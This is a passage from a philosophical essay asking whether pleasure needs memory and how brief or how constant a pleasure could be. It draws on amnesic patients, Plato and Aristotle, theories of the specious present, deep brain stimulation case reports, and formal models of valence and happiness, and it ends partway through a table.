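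His sense of himself survived too. Philippi and colleagues secretly put black make-up on his nose and showed him a mirror 15 minutes later. He wiped it off and wondered aloud how it had got there. On each of two days, he looked through 32 photographs, half of which included him, and made no mistakes in recognizing himself, even though some were taken decades after his amnesia began. When he moved a box around a screen and the computer sometimes took over, he judged how much control he had as accurately as healthy people did. When asked what it was like to be him, he said he was a normal person with a bad memory.

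However, his idea of his own personality is out of date. He rates himself as introverted, which he was before the infection, but his mother and sister rate him as extraverted.

R also wrongly claims that he can smell. Blindfolded, he failed to identify a lemon held under his nose. When the researchers removed the blindfold, he said that he could smell it, and suggested that "sight makes things easier". He cannot taste the difference between sugar, salt and plain water either, so researchers could not test the pleasure of sweetness in him. Since he reports smells that he apparently cannot detect, he might also report pleasures that he does not have, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond his word.

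### Ice water and warm water

The most carefully controlled measurements of R's feelings concern pain. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which R put one hand into circulating water at 0°C on four separate days, twice with each hand. Before each test he put the same hand into water at 33°C. A curtain hid his hand, and nobody told him beforehand which temperature to expect. He moved a slider to show either how intense or how unpleasant the pain was. Because of his amnesia, the experimenters repeated the instructions every 30 seconds.

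His ratings reached the maximum of 10 in three of the cold tests and 8.7 in the other. He took his hand out after an average of 87 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men in the same task. An expert who scored silent videos of his face without knowing the water temperature saw some expression of pain 36% of the time in cold water and never in warm water. His heart rate and the electrical conductance of his skin also rose in the cold.

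These measures agree, so it is unlikely that R was only saying what seemed appropriate. The comparison is inexact because R was 55 and the healthy men were 29 on average. Still, his pain was clearly not weaker than normal. Feinstein and colleagues think the missing regions may usually help control pain rather than produce it.

Preserved pain does not prove that pleasure is preserved too, since the brain may produce them in different ways. Damage to a rat's ventral pallidum, for example, abolishes liking while leaving disgust intact. The slider could not have detected pleasure, because its lowest setting for unpleasantness, "not at all unpleasant", applies equally to a neutral feeling and a delightful one. The only direct evidence of pleasure in the experiment is what R said in the warm water. He called it "comfortable" on one day and said "It feels good" on another, before turning the remark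 into a joke.

There is also evidence that damage to the insula can weaken pleasure. In *The Insula and Evaluative Processes*, patients with insular damage rated pictures as less emotionally arousing than patients with damage elsewhere did, and gave much less extreme ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant the pictures were. This doesn't contradict the report on B outright, because a feeling can weaken without disappearing, and judging a picture to be pleasant is different from enjoying it. Other parts of R's brain have also had decades to take over from the missing ones. But the result suggests that B and R may feel some things less strongly than they would have without the damage.

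### Which kinds of memory were missing

R has lost only some of the abilities that the word "memory" covers, though people often describe patients like him as having no memory. The table shows how well each kind of memory works in his case.

| Kind of memory | What it holds | How well it works in R |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | Events in one's own life | Almost nothing since 1980 and little from the decade before, but many events from childhood |
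| Semantic | Facts and the meanings of words | Normal vocabulary, though he knows few words that entered English after 1970 |
| Procedural | Skills and habits | Normal; he learned to trace a shape seen in a mirror and kept the skill for hours |
| Working | Information in use, for some seconds | Normal; he can repeat six digits |
| Very brief holding of signals | The last fraction of a second of sound, sight or touch | Apparently normal, since he follows speech and music |

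R mainly lost the ability to form lasting new memories of events and facts, and the five patients who watched the films had the same difficulty. These five patients stayed happy after forgetting most or all of the comedy, so feeling happy does not require a lasting record of the cause. Someone building hedonium could leave out a memory store for past events, at least if nothing else in the system depended on it.

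The same cases give no reason to think that pleasure can exist without working memory. Someone watching a comedy has to remember the beginning of a joke until the punchline and know what the words mean. Without those abilities, the patients might never have become happy. Enjoying a warm bath requires much less, but when R enjoyed one, his working memory was intact, and he had language and a sense of self. The cases also don't show whether a feeling could exist in a system that held no signal for even a fraction of a second.

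R's case is also compatible with Bennett Helm's theory, on which a pleasure has to belong to a larger pattern of concern. R told his interviewer that he knew who he was, what he needed and how to survive, and he gets angry when caregivers restrict his independence. Those concerns don't depend on remembering yesterday. Since R seems to have a sense of self, evidence about pleasure without one has to come from other people, such as experienced meditators.

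It would be very hard to find a patient who could show that pleasure survives the loss of working memory. To rate a feeling, a person has to keep the question in mind while answering, and R needed reminders every 30 seconds even though his working memory was normal. Someone who forgot each question as soon as it ended might enjoy the warm water just as much but could not report it.

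## Plato's mollusc and the shortest possible pleasure

Nobody has found a patient who has lost every kind of memory and can still describe a feeling. In the *Philebus*, Plato imagined a creature with no memory as part of an argument about whether pleasure alone could make a life good. Harold Fowler's 1925 translation calls the creature a mollusc.

### What the mollusc lacks

Socrates and Protarchus are trying to decide what the good is. They agree that it must be sufficient, meaning that someone who had it would need nothing else. Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, says he would gladly spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures and would want nothing more. Socrates then asks what would follow if he had no mind, memory, knowledge or true opinion:

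1. Without intelligence, he would not know whether he was enjoying himself.
2. Without memory, he could not remember having enjoyed himself, and no recollection of his present pleasure would stay with him.
3. Without true opinion, he could not think that he was enjoying himself even while he was.
4. Without the power to calculate, he could not work out that he would enjoy himself later.

Socrates concludes that this would be the life of a mollusc or an oyster. He asks whether anyone could choose it, and Protarchus has no answer.

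Socrates' points about intelligence and opinion concern knowing that one is pleased, while those about memory and calculation concern past and future pleasures. Only his closing question is about choice. He never denies that the pleasure exists, and his point about opinion seems to assume that it does, since Protarchus would fail to recognise his pleasure "at the time when you were enjoying it". The argument against Protarchus is also stronger if the mollusc feels pleasure. If it felt nothing, Protarchus could refuse its life and still maintain that pleasure is the good.

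Katharine O'Reilly, in *The Jellyfish's Pleasures*, reads the passage differently. She thinks Plato first assumes that a life without thought could be the most pleasant one, and then shows that it could not be. The Greek word that Fowler translates as "mollusc" probably meant a jellyfish, which ancient writers considered barely different from a plant. In another dialogue, the *Timaeus*, Plato says that a change in one part of the body is felt only if it spreads to the mind. The jellyfish has no mind, so although its body might undergo the restoration that Plato identifies with pleasure, the animal would not enjoy it.

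O'Reilly accepts that the usual translation implies that the creature feels pleasure. She prefers "even if you were enjoying, you would not be aware of enjoying", which leaves open whether it does. Greek normally marks "even if" with an extra word, so she has to suppose that the word dropped out or that an earlier part of the sentence conveys the same meaning.

Her reading may be right about Plato, but it combines two requirements that need not be met together. A signal could affect a whole animal without the animal forming any belief about it. People absorbed in dancing, for example, often enjoy it without thinking about whether they are enjoying it. Unlike the mollusc, a dancer could form that thought if asked, and under Joseph LeDoux and Richard Brown's higher-order theory, this difference would count against the mollusc feeling pleasure. But that conclusion depends on their theory, and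 Socrates' remarks about ignorance, forgetting and planning don't establish it.

Protarchus's reluctance to choose the life doesn't establish it either. In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle remarks that nobody would choose to keep a child's level of thought for life, however much they enjoyed what children enjoy. Children obviously have pleasures, so people can turn down a life because of what it lacks without doubting that it is pleasant.

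### Crisp's oyster

The best-known modern version of the mollusc appears in Roger Crisp's *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997). A soul in heaven is waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers it the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster. Haydn will be successful, cheerful and popular, and will die at 77. The oyster will have only a mild bodily pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath, but its life can be as long as the soul likes.

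Crisp uses the case to test Jeremy Bentham's view that the value of a pleasure depends only on its intensity and duration. If Haydn's life were on average a thousand times as pleasant as the oyster's, the oyster's life would match Haydn's in total pleasure after 77,000 years. Many people think the oyster's life would never be as valuable, however long it lasted. They disagree with Bentham about value, but both sides assume that the oyster feels something.

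The oyster therefore can't be evidence that such a simple mind would have pleasure. Comparing it to a drunk bather also makes its pleasure too easy to imagine, because even a very drunk person has a human brain and can usually remember the last few seconds.

Crisp adds that the oyster enjoys its ten millionth bask in the water as much as its first. This is easy to believe of a creature with no memory, which could not grow bored by comparing one bask with another. But if nothing connects one moment of its life with the next, its 77,000 years consist of very many separate pleasures, each as short as a pleasure can be. Whether the oyster feels anything then depends on how short a pleasure can be.

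### Aristotle on pleasure at a moment

Aristotle thought that pleasure is complete at any moment, so making it last longer does not add anything that was missing. He compared it to seeing, since a person who looks at a tree for a minute sees it just as fully at the start of the minute as at the end. Building a temple, by contrast, involves different kinds of work, such as fitting the stones together and fluting the columns, and each is unfinished until the temple stands.

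Aristotle also argues that pleasure has no speed. People can walk quickly or become pleased quickly, but they cannot *be* pleased quickly. In another translation of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says outright that a movement must take time but a feeling of pleasure need not.

Something can be complete at every moment of a period without being able to exist for only a moment. A car has a definite speed at each instant of a journey, but only because it is moving during the surrounding time, so a car that existed for a single instant would have no speed. Pleasure might be similar, in which case a builder of hedonium could not make pleasures as short as the hardware allowed. Aristotle says that pleasure does not arise without activity, such as seeing or thinking, so even on his view an isolated instant would need to contain an activity for the pleasure to accompany.

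Several recent philosophers hold that all experience takes time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010), Brian O'Shaughnessy thought that experience consists of processes and events and has to keep renewing itself even when its content stays the same. Matthew Soteriou argues that what someone experiences at an instant depends on what they experience during an interval around it. On either view, a pleasure can stay unchanged but must last for some time.

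### Three models of the specious present

When people hear a short tune, they seem to hear one note give way to the next, rather than working out the order afterwards. William James used the term "specious present" for the brief stretch of time that people seem to experience all at once as now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present* mentions estimates of its length from about 0.3 seconds, which Galen Strawson favours, to the psychologist Ernst Pöppel's two or three seconds. The entry suggests testing the longer estimates by clapping three times, about a second apart, and considering whether you are still directly aware of the first clap when you hear the third. Most people would probably say they are not.

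On the cinematic model, experience is a rapid series of still snapshots, each momentary or very brief. Philippe Chuard, who defends the model, thinks that people only seem to perceive change, because the snapshots differ slightly, the gaps between them are too small to notice, and memory links each snapshot to earlier ones. This model is the most favourable to pleasure without memory of the previous instant, because if a snapshot can be pleasant, it is pleasant whatever came before it. A creature without that memory would lack only the impression that its pleasure had been going on for a while.

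Barry Dainton objects to the cinematic model by imagining five people beside a tennis court who open their eyes in turn, each for a moment. Between them they have five successive views of the game, but nobody sees the ball move. The objection is strong against the model as an explanation of how people see movement, but much weaker against momentary pleasure. If each of the five instead tasted honey for a moment, nobody would experience a lasting sweetness, but each might still enjoy the taste.

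On the retentional model, each experience is also momentary, or nearly so, but its content spans a stretch of time. Edmund Husserl, who developed the best-known version, thought that every moment of consciousness includes an impression of what is happening now, a "retention" of what has just happened and some openness to what comes next. Retention makes the current note sound like the continuation of a tune, and it differs from an ordinary memory, which someone calls up later.

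If Husserl is right that all consciousness has this structure, a creature that kept nothing of the previous instant would feel no pleasure, because it would not be conscious. But someone could accept retentions as an explanation of how people hear tunes and deny that a simple feeling needs them. Many of the model's current defenders think an experience represents the recent past as a newspaper story represents events, which means that it can be false. Someone might then build a mind that existed for an instant and seemed to itself to have been happy for a full second. Ian Phillips would reject this, because he thinks retentions depend on a real connection with the past and could not occur in an isolated moment.

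On the extensional model, experiences take up time. The experience of hearing two notes lasts about as long as the notes do, and its earlier and later parts form one experience even though the person is never aware of both at the same moment. The person doesn't need to remember the first note, so a creature that remembered nothing could feel a pleasure lasting half a second, though the pleasure would need to have some duration.

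How short a pleasure could be depends on whether an extended experience has shorter experiences as parts. Dainton thinks it does, down to some smallest length greater than zero. Geoffrey Lee, whose theory is closer to the retentional model, thinks experiences are brief "atoms". They take a little time, because the brain processes he identifies with them do, but they contain no shorter experiences. If a pleasure were an atom of this kind, half of it would not be an experience at all.

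### How long the brain takes to form a percept

Measurements of the shortest experiences also vary, from 25 to 240 milliseconds depending on the task and the stimulus, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A one-millisecond flash of light can produce a visual experience lasting 100 to 400 milliseconds, so a very short stimulus does not necessarily produce an equally short experience.

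Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016), in *Time Slices*, argue that a long period of unconscious processing comes before each conscious percept. Their main evidence is an experiment with pairs of vertical bars slightly out of line. People were shown one pair offset in one direction, then immediately another pair offset in the opposite direction. The two presentations took 60 milliseconds altogether, and people saw a single pair with an offset that combined the two. A magnetic pulse to the back of the brain could make either the first or the second offset count for more, even as late as 400 milliseconds after the bars. The brain had apparently not finished combining the offsets by then, so the final percept could not yet have existed.

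On this basis, Herzog and colleagues propose a model with two stages. The brain first analyses colour, position, movement and duration unconsciously and in fine detail. When the processing settles into a stable pattern, which they call an attractor state, all the results become conscious together. In this model, even duration is only a label. A person who sees a line for 50 milliseconds has an experience that includes the information "50 milliseconds", but the experience itself does not last that long.

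The experiment measures how long a percept takes to appear, not how long it lasts. Herzog and colleagues say that 400 milliseconds is a lower bound on the duration of percepts in this experiment, but that doesn't follow, because a percept that takes 400 milliseconds to appear could last for less time than that. Elsewhere they leave open whether a percept persists until the next one replaces it, like the display on a digital watch, or vanishes at once and leaves a gap in which the person experiences nothing.

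Later experiments used streams of lines that spread outwards from the centre of a screen. If one line in a stream is offset, people see the others as offset too, although they are straight. Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, found that people could not report several offsets separately when they fell within the same window of time, which lasted up to 450 milliseconds in some observers. Two offsets close together but in different windows did not combine. A window also seems hard to interrupt. Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024), in *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, showed people a ring in the middle of the stream, and the offsets before and after it still combined. Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026), in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception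 of visual stimuli*, used scalp recordings of electrical activity to identify two distinct stages of brain activity in the same task.

These results support a delay of several hundred milliseconds for some visual percepts, though Herzog is an author of all the studies. They give less support to the idea that experience as a whole comes in separate frames. Peter White reviewed the evidence for such frames in 2018 and found no consistent figure for how long one lasts. *What Happens in a Moment* (Elliott and Giersch, 2016) discusses an older proposal that the brain treats everything within 50 to 60 milliseconds as simultaneous, but reports signs that the brain processes some events within that time one after another.

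All of this evidence concerns perception. Nobody has measured the shortest pleasure, and the brain may take more or less time to make a taste pleasant than to combine two pairs of bars.

### A pleasure that takes 300 milliseconds

Suppose, for illustration, that a pleasure process in a brain takes 300 milliseconds and consists of 300 one-millisecond steps. A computer could run the same steps at other speeds. The table lists elapsed time and the number of steps completed separately.

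| How the process runs | Clock time | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 300 milliseconds | 300 |
| Stopped after one millisecond | 1 millisecond | 1 |
| A thousand times faster | 0.3 milliseconds | 300 |
| With an hour's pause between steps | About twelve and a half days | 300 |

Whether anything is felt when the process stops after one millisecond depends on what the 300 milliseconds are for. If the brain needs them to prepare the pleasure, as Herzog and colleagues think it needs time to prepare a percept, then nothing is felt when the process stops that early. If the pleasure is present throughout, Aristotle's view suggests that one millisecond of it is a complete pleasure. Dainton could accept a very short pleasure, but one millisecond is below his smallest length. Lee would say there was no pleasure if the whole 300 milliseconds made up one atom. The one-millisecond flash of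 light doesn't settle this, because the brain goes on working long after the flash ends, whereas here the processing itself stops.

The fast version takes less time than the stopped one but completes every step. If feeling depends on the steps and how each leads to the next, the fast version has the whole pleasure. Functionalism tends to support this view, since speeding up all the causes and effects equally leaves their relations unchanged. The pleasure might even seem to last just as long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes how long an experience takes by the clock from how long it feels, and the two can differ, as when someone waits for a pan to boil. On this view, a builder could fit a thousand such pleasures into the time a brain needs for one.

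Someone who thinks that feeling depends on the brain's physical rhythms would disagree. Georg Northoff, for example, links the experience of time to slow waves of activity in the cortex. If feeling required those waves at their usual frequency, a process that finished in 0.3 milliseconds would be too fast to feel like anything.

In *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration*, Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2023) found that the length of the integration window depends on absolute time and not on how many lines people see. This doesn't show that clock time matters more than the number of processing steps in the brain. The experimenters could show lines faster, but they could not make neurons work faster, so clock time and processing steps still went together. Only a mind running at a different speed could separate them,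 and it would report the same feelings either way, because its reports would come from the same steps.

A process paused between steps would not register the pauses, so if the steps are what matter, the pleasure would feel the same as normal. It is harder to say when the pleasure would occur. On Herzog and colleagues' model, it might occur only at the end, after twelve and a half days of preparation. On the extensional model, it would have to be spread over all that time, with 299 gaps, and defenders of the model could reasonably doubt that the pieces still formed one experience.

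If a momentary state were enough for pleasure, a computer paused in the right state might feel pleasure for as long as the pause lasted. It could have an hour of bliss while computing nothing and using almost no energy. Few people would believe that a frozen machine was enjoying itself. Aristotle's requirement of activity rules out such pleasure, and so does any theory on which experience is a process.

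If pleasure needs a process, it also needs something like memory, though far less than R or the other amnesic patients had. Each step must start from the previous step's result, so the system has to hold that result for at least as long as the next step takes. The mollusc could do this without being able to recall, believe or expect anything.

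## Electrodes in the reward system and constant pleasure

A process can keep running while its result stays the same. Anyone building hedonium would probably want the pleasure process to run this way, at one high level and without end. The closest test in people is electrical stimulation of the brain's reward circuits. Patients could describe its effects, but their descriptions don't always make clear that they felt pleasure.

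### Patients who stimulated themselves

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work to receive a weak electric current in certain parts of the brain. Some pressed a lever for it more than 1,000 times an hour. In the same decade Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, implanted electrodes in people with severe depression, schizophrenia or epilepsy, and he later gave a few of them buttons to stimulate their own brains.

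The most famous of these patients was a 24-year-old man known as B-19. Heath was trying to cure his depression and attraction to men. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, B-19 pressed his button about 1,500 times in one three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended. Heath wrote that the current gave him "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth (goodwill)". It also aroused him sexually.

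*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode implanted in her right thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She could adjust the current herself. The stimulation caused erotic sensations, and at times she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and hygiene. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* adds that she repeatedly disturbed her heart rhythm this way and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

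Many textbooks present such patients as overwhelmed by pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure*, argue that the current may have made them want more of it without giving them much pleasure. Heath never quoted B-19 as saying that it felt nice. The current aroused B-19 without causing an orgasm, and it made him want sex rather than substituting for it. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* notes that Heath stimulated this region in 54 patients and produced varying degrees of arousal, but never an orgasm. If the current made the button seem intensely attractive, B-19 could have felt compelled to press it without enjoying the result. He might also have felt that life had suddenly become more inviting, which a doctor could easily have recorded as pleasure.

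Heath had partly conceded the point in 1963, when he concluded in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* that people will stimulate some brain regions very often for reasons other than pleasure. He based this on two patients.

The argument is a good reason not to use the rate of pressing as a measure of pleasure, but it is much weaker evidence that B-19 felt none. Heath listed pleasure among the effects, a psychiatrist summarising a patient's feelings may leave out the exclamations, and many pleasures don't involve orgasm. Portenoy's patient is a better example of wanting without much pleasure, because she described anxiety mixed with the erotic sensations and became so thirsty during a session that she drank a lot. However, in Nautilus's retelling the stimulation felt extremely good, while Berridge and Kringelbach emphasise her thirst and anxiety.

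Berridge and Kringelbach accept that other electrodes may produce real pleasure. In Scientific American, they describe an amputee with pain in his missing limb. Stimulating part of his brainstem relieved the pain and gave him deep feelings of pleasure.

### Smiles, euphoria and voltage

Modern deep brain stimulation usually delivers continuous pulses at a setting chosen by a doctor, so the patient doesn't have to press anything. Reports of happiness therefore no longer come from someone who is trying to get more current, which removes one reason to doubt them.

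In *What's in a "smile?"* (2004), Michael Okun and colleagues tested electrodes near the nucleus accumbens of a woman with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. When they stimulated one side of her brain, she smiled with the opposite half of her face and became euphoric. Both effects ended when the current stopped. The half smile suggests that the current was driving her facial muscles fairly directly, so the smile alone would be poor evidence of feeling, and her euphoria is better evidence.

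The same group later tested six patients with the disorder. *Smile and laughter induction and intraoperative predictors of response* (2010) reports that five smiled during surgery, and that some smiles became natural laughter at higher voltages. Mood rose with voltage at the electrode contacts that produced smiles but tended to fall at the others, so the patients were not simply reporting better moods whenever the voltage rose. One patient said, "I feel like I've just won a cruise," according to Psychiatric News.

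The clearest account of how happiness can vary with voltage concerns a 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed his case in 2012. He already had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, and Synofzik was adjusting them after a battery change. At each setting the man rated his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10. Nautilus gives these results:

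| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the patient broke into a huge smile and said it was like being high on drugs. They settled on 3 volts. The next day he felt fine but asked for a higher setting so that he could be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, partly because a person in permanent rapture might be unable to experience good events as good.

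Wanting alone does not easily explain these ratings. The man rated how he felt, and at 5 volts he thought the feeling was too strong, whereas wanting would have led him to ask for more. But he spent only a short time at 4 volts, so his case can't show whether the feeling would have lasted.

### Whether the euphoria fades

The first woman's doctors tested her again over the following year while she received long-term stimulation. *Long-term habituation of the smile response with deep brain stimulation* (2006) reports that the current still produced smiles one and two months after surgery, but not from the third month to the twelfth. Leaving the stimulator off for long periods did not bring the smiles back. In the group of six, smiles and laughter were less common at one and two months and absent in later tests.

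Two years later, the electrodes were still working, although the current no longer made anyone laugh. Patients who had laughed more during surgery showed greater improvement in their obsessive-compulsive symptoms at that point. The brain seems to have adapted to the stimulation's effect on laughter but not to its effect on symptoms. However, the follow-up results concern smiles and laughter, and a person may still feel good after the stimulation stops making them smile or laugh.

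Fading can also happen much faster. When surgeons stimulated the left thalamus of a patient with multiple sclerosis, the patient smiled and felt happy. The smile faded after about a minute and returned when they repeated the stimulation. Here too, the smile's fading is better documented than any fading of the happiness.

Some patients become hypomanic, meaning abnormally elated and energetic, when doctors start or change stimulation. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports that these episodes usually last no more than a few days. This doesn't show that patients adapted to the stimulation, because doctors generally adjusted the settings when an episode occurred, and nobody knows how long the elation would have lasted if they hadn't.

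Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who treats severe depression, stimulates a different area, in the cortex near the base of the brain. Her first patient felt a sudden lift, like seeing the first shoots of spring. The feeling vanished when the current stopped. Patients improved gradually over the following months, and the lasting benefit was unrelated to euphoria. Mayberg compares the treatment to taking a foot off the brake, because she thinks it removes something painful without adding anything pleasant.

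These cases make it likely that a human brain resists being kept in euphoria by a constant current. This may be due to a feature of brains that an engineer could leave out, or pleasure itself may consist in some kind of change.

### Pleasure as restoration and contrast

In the *Philebus*, Plato's Socrates describes pleasure as the return of a living thing to its natural condition. Thirst disturbs the body, and drinking is pleasant because it restores the balance. Once the body is back in balance, the pleasure ends. Plato allowed for purer pleasures, such as the smell of a flower, but thought that these too fill a lack that nobody notices.

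Restoration can continue as long as the damage does. In another of Plato's dialogues, the *Gorgias*, Socrates compares a life of endless appetite to filling leaky jars, and his opponent Callicles replies that a pleasant life consists in having as much as possible flow in. Someone could build a machine with a deficit that grew as fast as the machine corrected it. The machine would feel steady pleasure, but it would also feel steady pain if the deficit hurt, as thirst does.

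Thomas Hobbes made a more general claim in 1655, that always sensing the same thing is almost the same as sensing nothing. He thought that someone who had only the sense of sight, and who looked forever at one object of unchanging shape and colour, would see it no more than people feel the bones in their own limbs. If Hobbes was right, constant pleasure would be impossible because nothing constant can be felt.

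Michel Cabanac's research on taste supports Plato more than Hobbes. In 1971 Cabanac and colleagues asked people to rate a sweet solution before and after they swallowed glucose syrup, and people found it less pleasant afterwards. *Modulation of Taste Affect by Hunger, Caloric Satiety, and Sensory-Specific Satiety* (Berridge, 1991) reports that some later experiments failed to find this change, but many others did.

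Berridge tested whether the effect of hunger and fullness on pleasure depends on how people interpret their own feelings by looking for the same effect in rats. Putting sweetened milk straight into rats' stomachs reduced their liking reactions to sugar at least as much as letting them eat a meal. The rats had not tasted the milk, so they can't have just grown tired of sweetness. Going without food for two days increased liking for a bittersweet mixture, though not for pure sugar, which may already have produced as many liking reactions as the rats could make. In a second experiment, liking fell further when the rats had just filled up on the food they were tasting. Disgust reactions did not change, so fullness made sugar less pleasant but not unpleasant.

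These results show that pleasantness depends on need, which is a state rather than a change. Eating normally removes the need for food, but a builder could hold a simulated hunger signal at a fixed level while a simulated sweet taste continued. Nothing in Cabanac's or Berridge's results implies that the sweetness would stop being pleasant.

Contrast also affects how animals respond to taste, even without a forebrain. *Reward comparison in chronic decerebrate rats* (1997) describes an experiment in which rats received squirts of a weak sugar solution or one ten times as strong, half a minute apart. On some days each rat received only one of the solutions, and on others the two alternated. Intact rats always licked more for the strong solution, and the difference was larger when the solutions alternated. Decerebrate rats licked more for the strong solution only when the two alternated.

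The brainstem alone can therefore retain something about one taste for half a minute and respond to the next taste in relation to it. This is a kind of short-term memory, far simpler than the working memory of the amnesic patients. To a decerebrate rat, strong sugar alone seems no better than weak sugar alone, roughly as a contrast theory of pleasure would predict. But the experiment measured only licking, and rats may lick more on some days than others, which could have hidden a small difference between the solutions.

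### Opponent processes

In 1974 Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed a mechanism that would make most strong feelings fade. An event triggers a primary reaction, the *a*-process, which gradually triggers an opposite reaction, the *b*-process. The person's feeling is the difference between the two. Parachutists, for example, are often terrified before a jump and elated after it, because the opposite reaction outlasts the terror.

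Suppose a current produces an *a*-process of 10 units, and the *b*-process grows from 0 to 7. The person's pleasure starts at 10 and settles at 3. When the current stops, the *a*-process ends at once but the *b*-process takes time to fade, so the person's level drops from 3 to −7 before recovering. Solomon and Corbit thought that repetition strengthens the *b*-process and disuse weakens it.

The theory explains why euphoria might fade over months of stimulation, but not why the first woman's smiles didn't return after long periods without stimulation. By then the *b*-process should have weakened. Her doctors suspected a lasting change in the brain.

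In this example the pleasure also never reaches zero. That would happen only if the *b*-process grew as strong as the *a*-process, which the theory doesn't require. According to the theory, then, pleasure weakens under constant stimulation but doesn't necessarily disappear. A mind built without the *b*-process would keep all 10 units of pleasure.

### Valence as falling free energy

The free-energy principle, a modern theory, puts Plato's idea in mathematical form. It holds that a brain continually predicts its sensory input. Surprise measures how improbable the actual input is according to the brain's model of the world. Free energy, *F*, is always at least as large as surprise, and a brain can reduce it by improving its predictions or by acting to make them come true.

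Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence as the rate at which free energy falls:

valence = −d*F*/d*t*

Valence is positive when *F* is falling, negative when it is rising, and neutral when it is constant, whether the level of surprise is low or high. Joffily and Coricelli give the example of a magic trick, which is most enjoyable when the audience works out how it was done and surprise drops. In their account, a fall that is speeding up corresponds to hope, and one that is slowing down corresponds to happiness.

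This definition limits how long pleasure can last. Suppose that *F* starts at *F*₀, falls at a constant rate *c*, and can't go below zero. The pleasure can then last at most *F*₀/*c*. With *F*₀ = 10 and *c* = 0.1 per second, that is 100 seconds. A pleasure half as strong could last 200 seconds, but strength multiplied by duration would still be 10.

*F* cannot fall below zero when there is a fixed list of possible sensations, because no probability can be greater than one. *F* can be negative for continuous quantities, such as temperature, but it still has a lowest value if the precision of the predictions is limited. The longest possible pleasure is then the distance to that value divided by *c*.

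To have another 100 seconds of pleasure, the system would first have to raise *F* back to 10, which would by definition be unpleasant. Raising *F* faster would shorten the displeasure but make it correspondingly more intense. Over any complete cycle, pleasure and displeasure add up to zero because *F* ends where it started. A builder might avoid this by deleting the mind when *F* reached zero and starting a new copy at 10, since no existing mind's free energy would have risen.

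Joffily and Coricelli calculate free energy separately at each level of a mind's model, from raw sensations up to abstract expectations. An old friend's unexpected visit can therefore be unpleasant at a low level, because it is surprising, and pleasant at a higher one, because it fulfils a wish to be near people one loves. A machine could keep free energy falling at one level while raising it at another, and then swap the two. There would always be pleasure at some level, but also equal displeasure at another.

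The theory has not been tested much as an account of feeling. Joffily and Coricelli compared two simulated learners in a changing environment. The one that used valence to set its learning rate did as well as a more complicated one that directly estimated how quickly the environment was changing. This shows that the valence signal is useful, but not that it feels like anything. Joffily and Coricelli leave comparing the signal with people's reports to future research. They also accept that the theory may seem hard to refute because its levels are flexible.

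Chronic pain is a serious difficulty for the definition. Because it treats good and bad feelings alike, a pain of constant strength 0.1 would need free energy to rise by 0.1 every second, or by more than three million in a year. A familiar backache seems unlikely to make a person's sensations ever more surprising. A defender could say that such pain consists of many small rises and falls, but then the falls should feel as good as the rises feel bad.

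*How mood tunes prediction* adapts the theory to longer-lasting states by linking mood to how a person *expects* free energy to change. A mind that always expected its predictions to improve might stay in a good mood indefinitely. It would normally learn from disappointments to expect less, but its builder could prevent that learning.

### A steady reward in the happiness equation

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, took a more empirical approach. People chose between safe rewards and gambles and repeatedly rated how happy they were. The researchers looked for an equation that predicted the ratings from recent events. As *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* sets it out, happiness on trial *t* is:

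Happiness(*t*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + *w*₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + *w*₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum covers all the trials so far, from *j* = 1 to *t*. CR is a chosen guaranteed reward, EV is the average return of a chosen gamble, and RPE is the prediction error, the gamble's outcome minus that average. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ show how much each kind of event matters, and *w*₀ is the person's baseline mood. The forgetting factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so older events count for less.

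Suppose that someone receives the same certain reward *r* on every trial and never gambles. EV and RPE are then always zero, which leaves:

Happiness(*t*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*r*(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵗ⁻¹)

As the trials continue, this approaches *w*₀ + *w*₁*r*/(1 − γ). If *w*₁ and *r* are positive, the reward keeps happiness above the baseline for as long as it continues. In a model containing only prediction error, a fully expected reward adds nothing because it produces no error. If the first reward comes as a surprise, its effect is multiplied by γ on each later trial. The table shows both models with *r* = 1, γ = 0.5 and weights of 1, leaving out the baseline.

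| Trial | Added by certain rewards | Added by prediction error alone, after a surprising first reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
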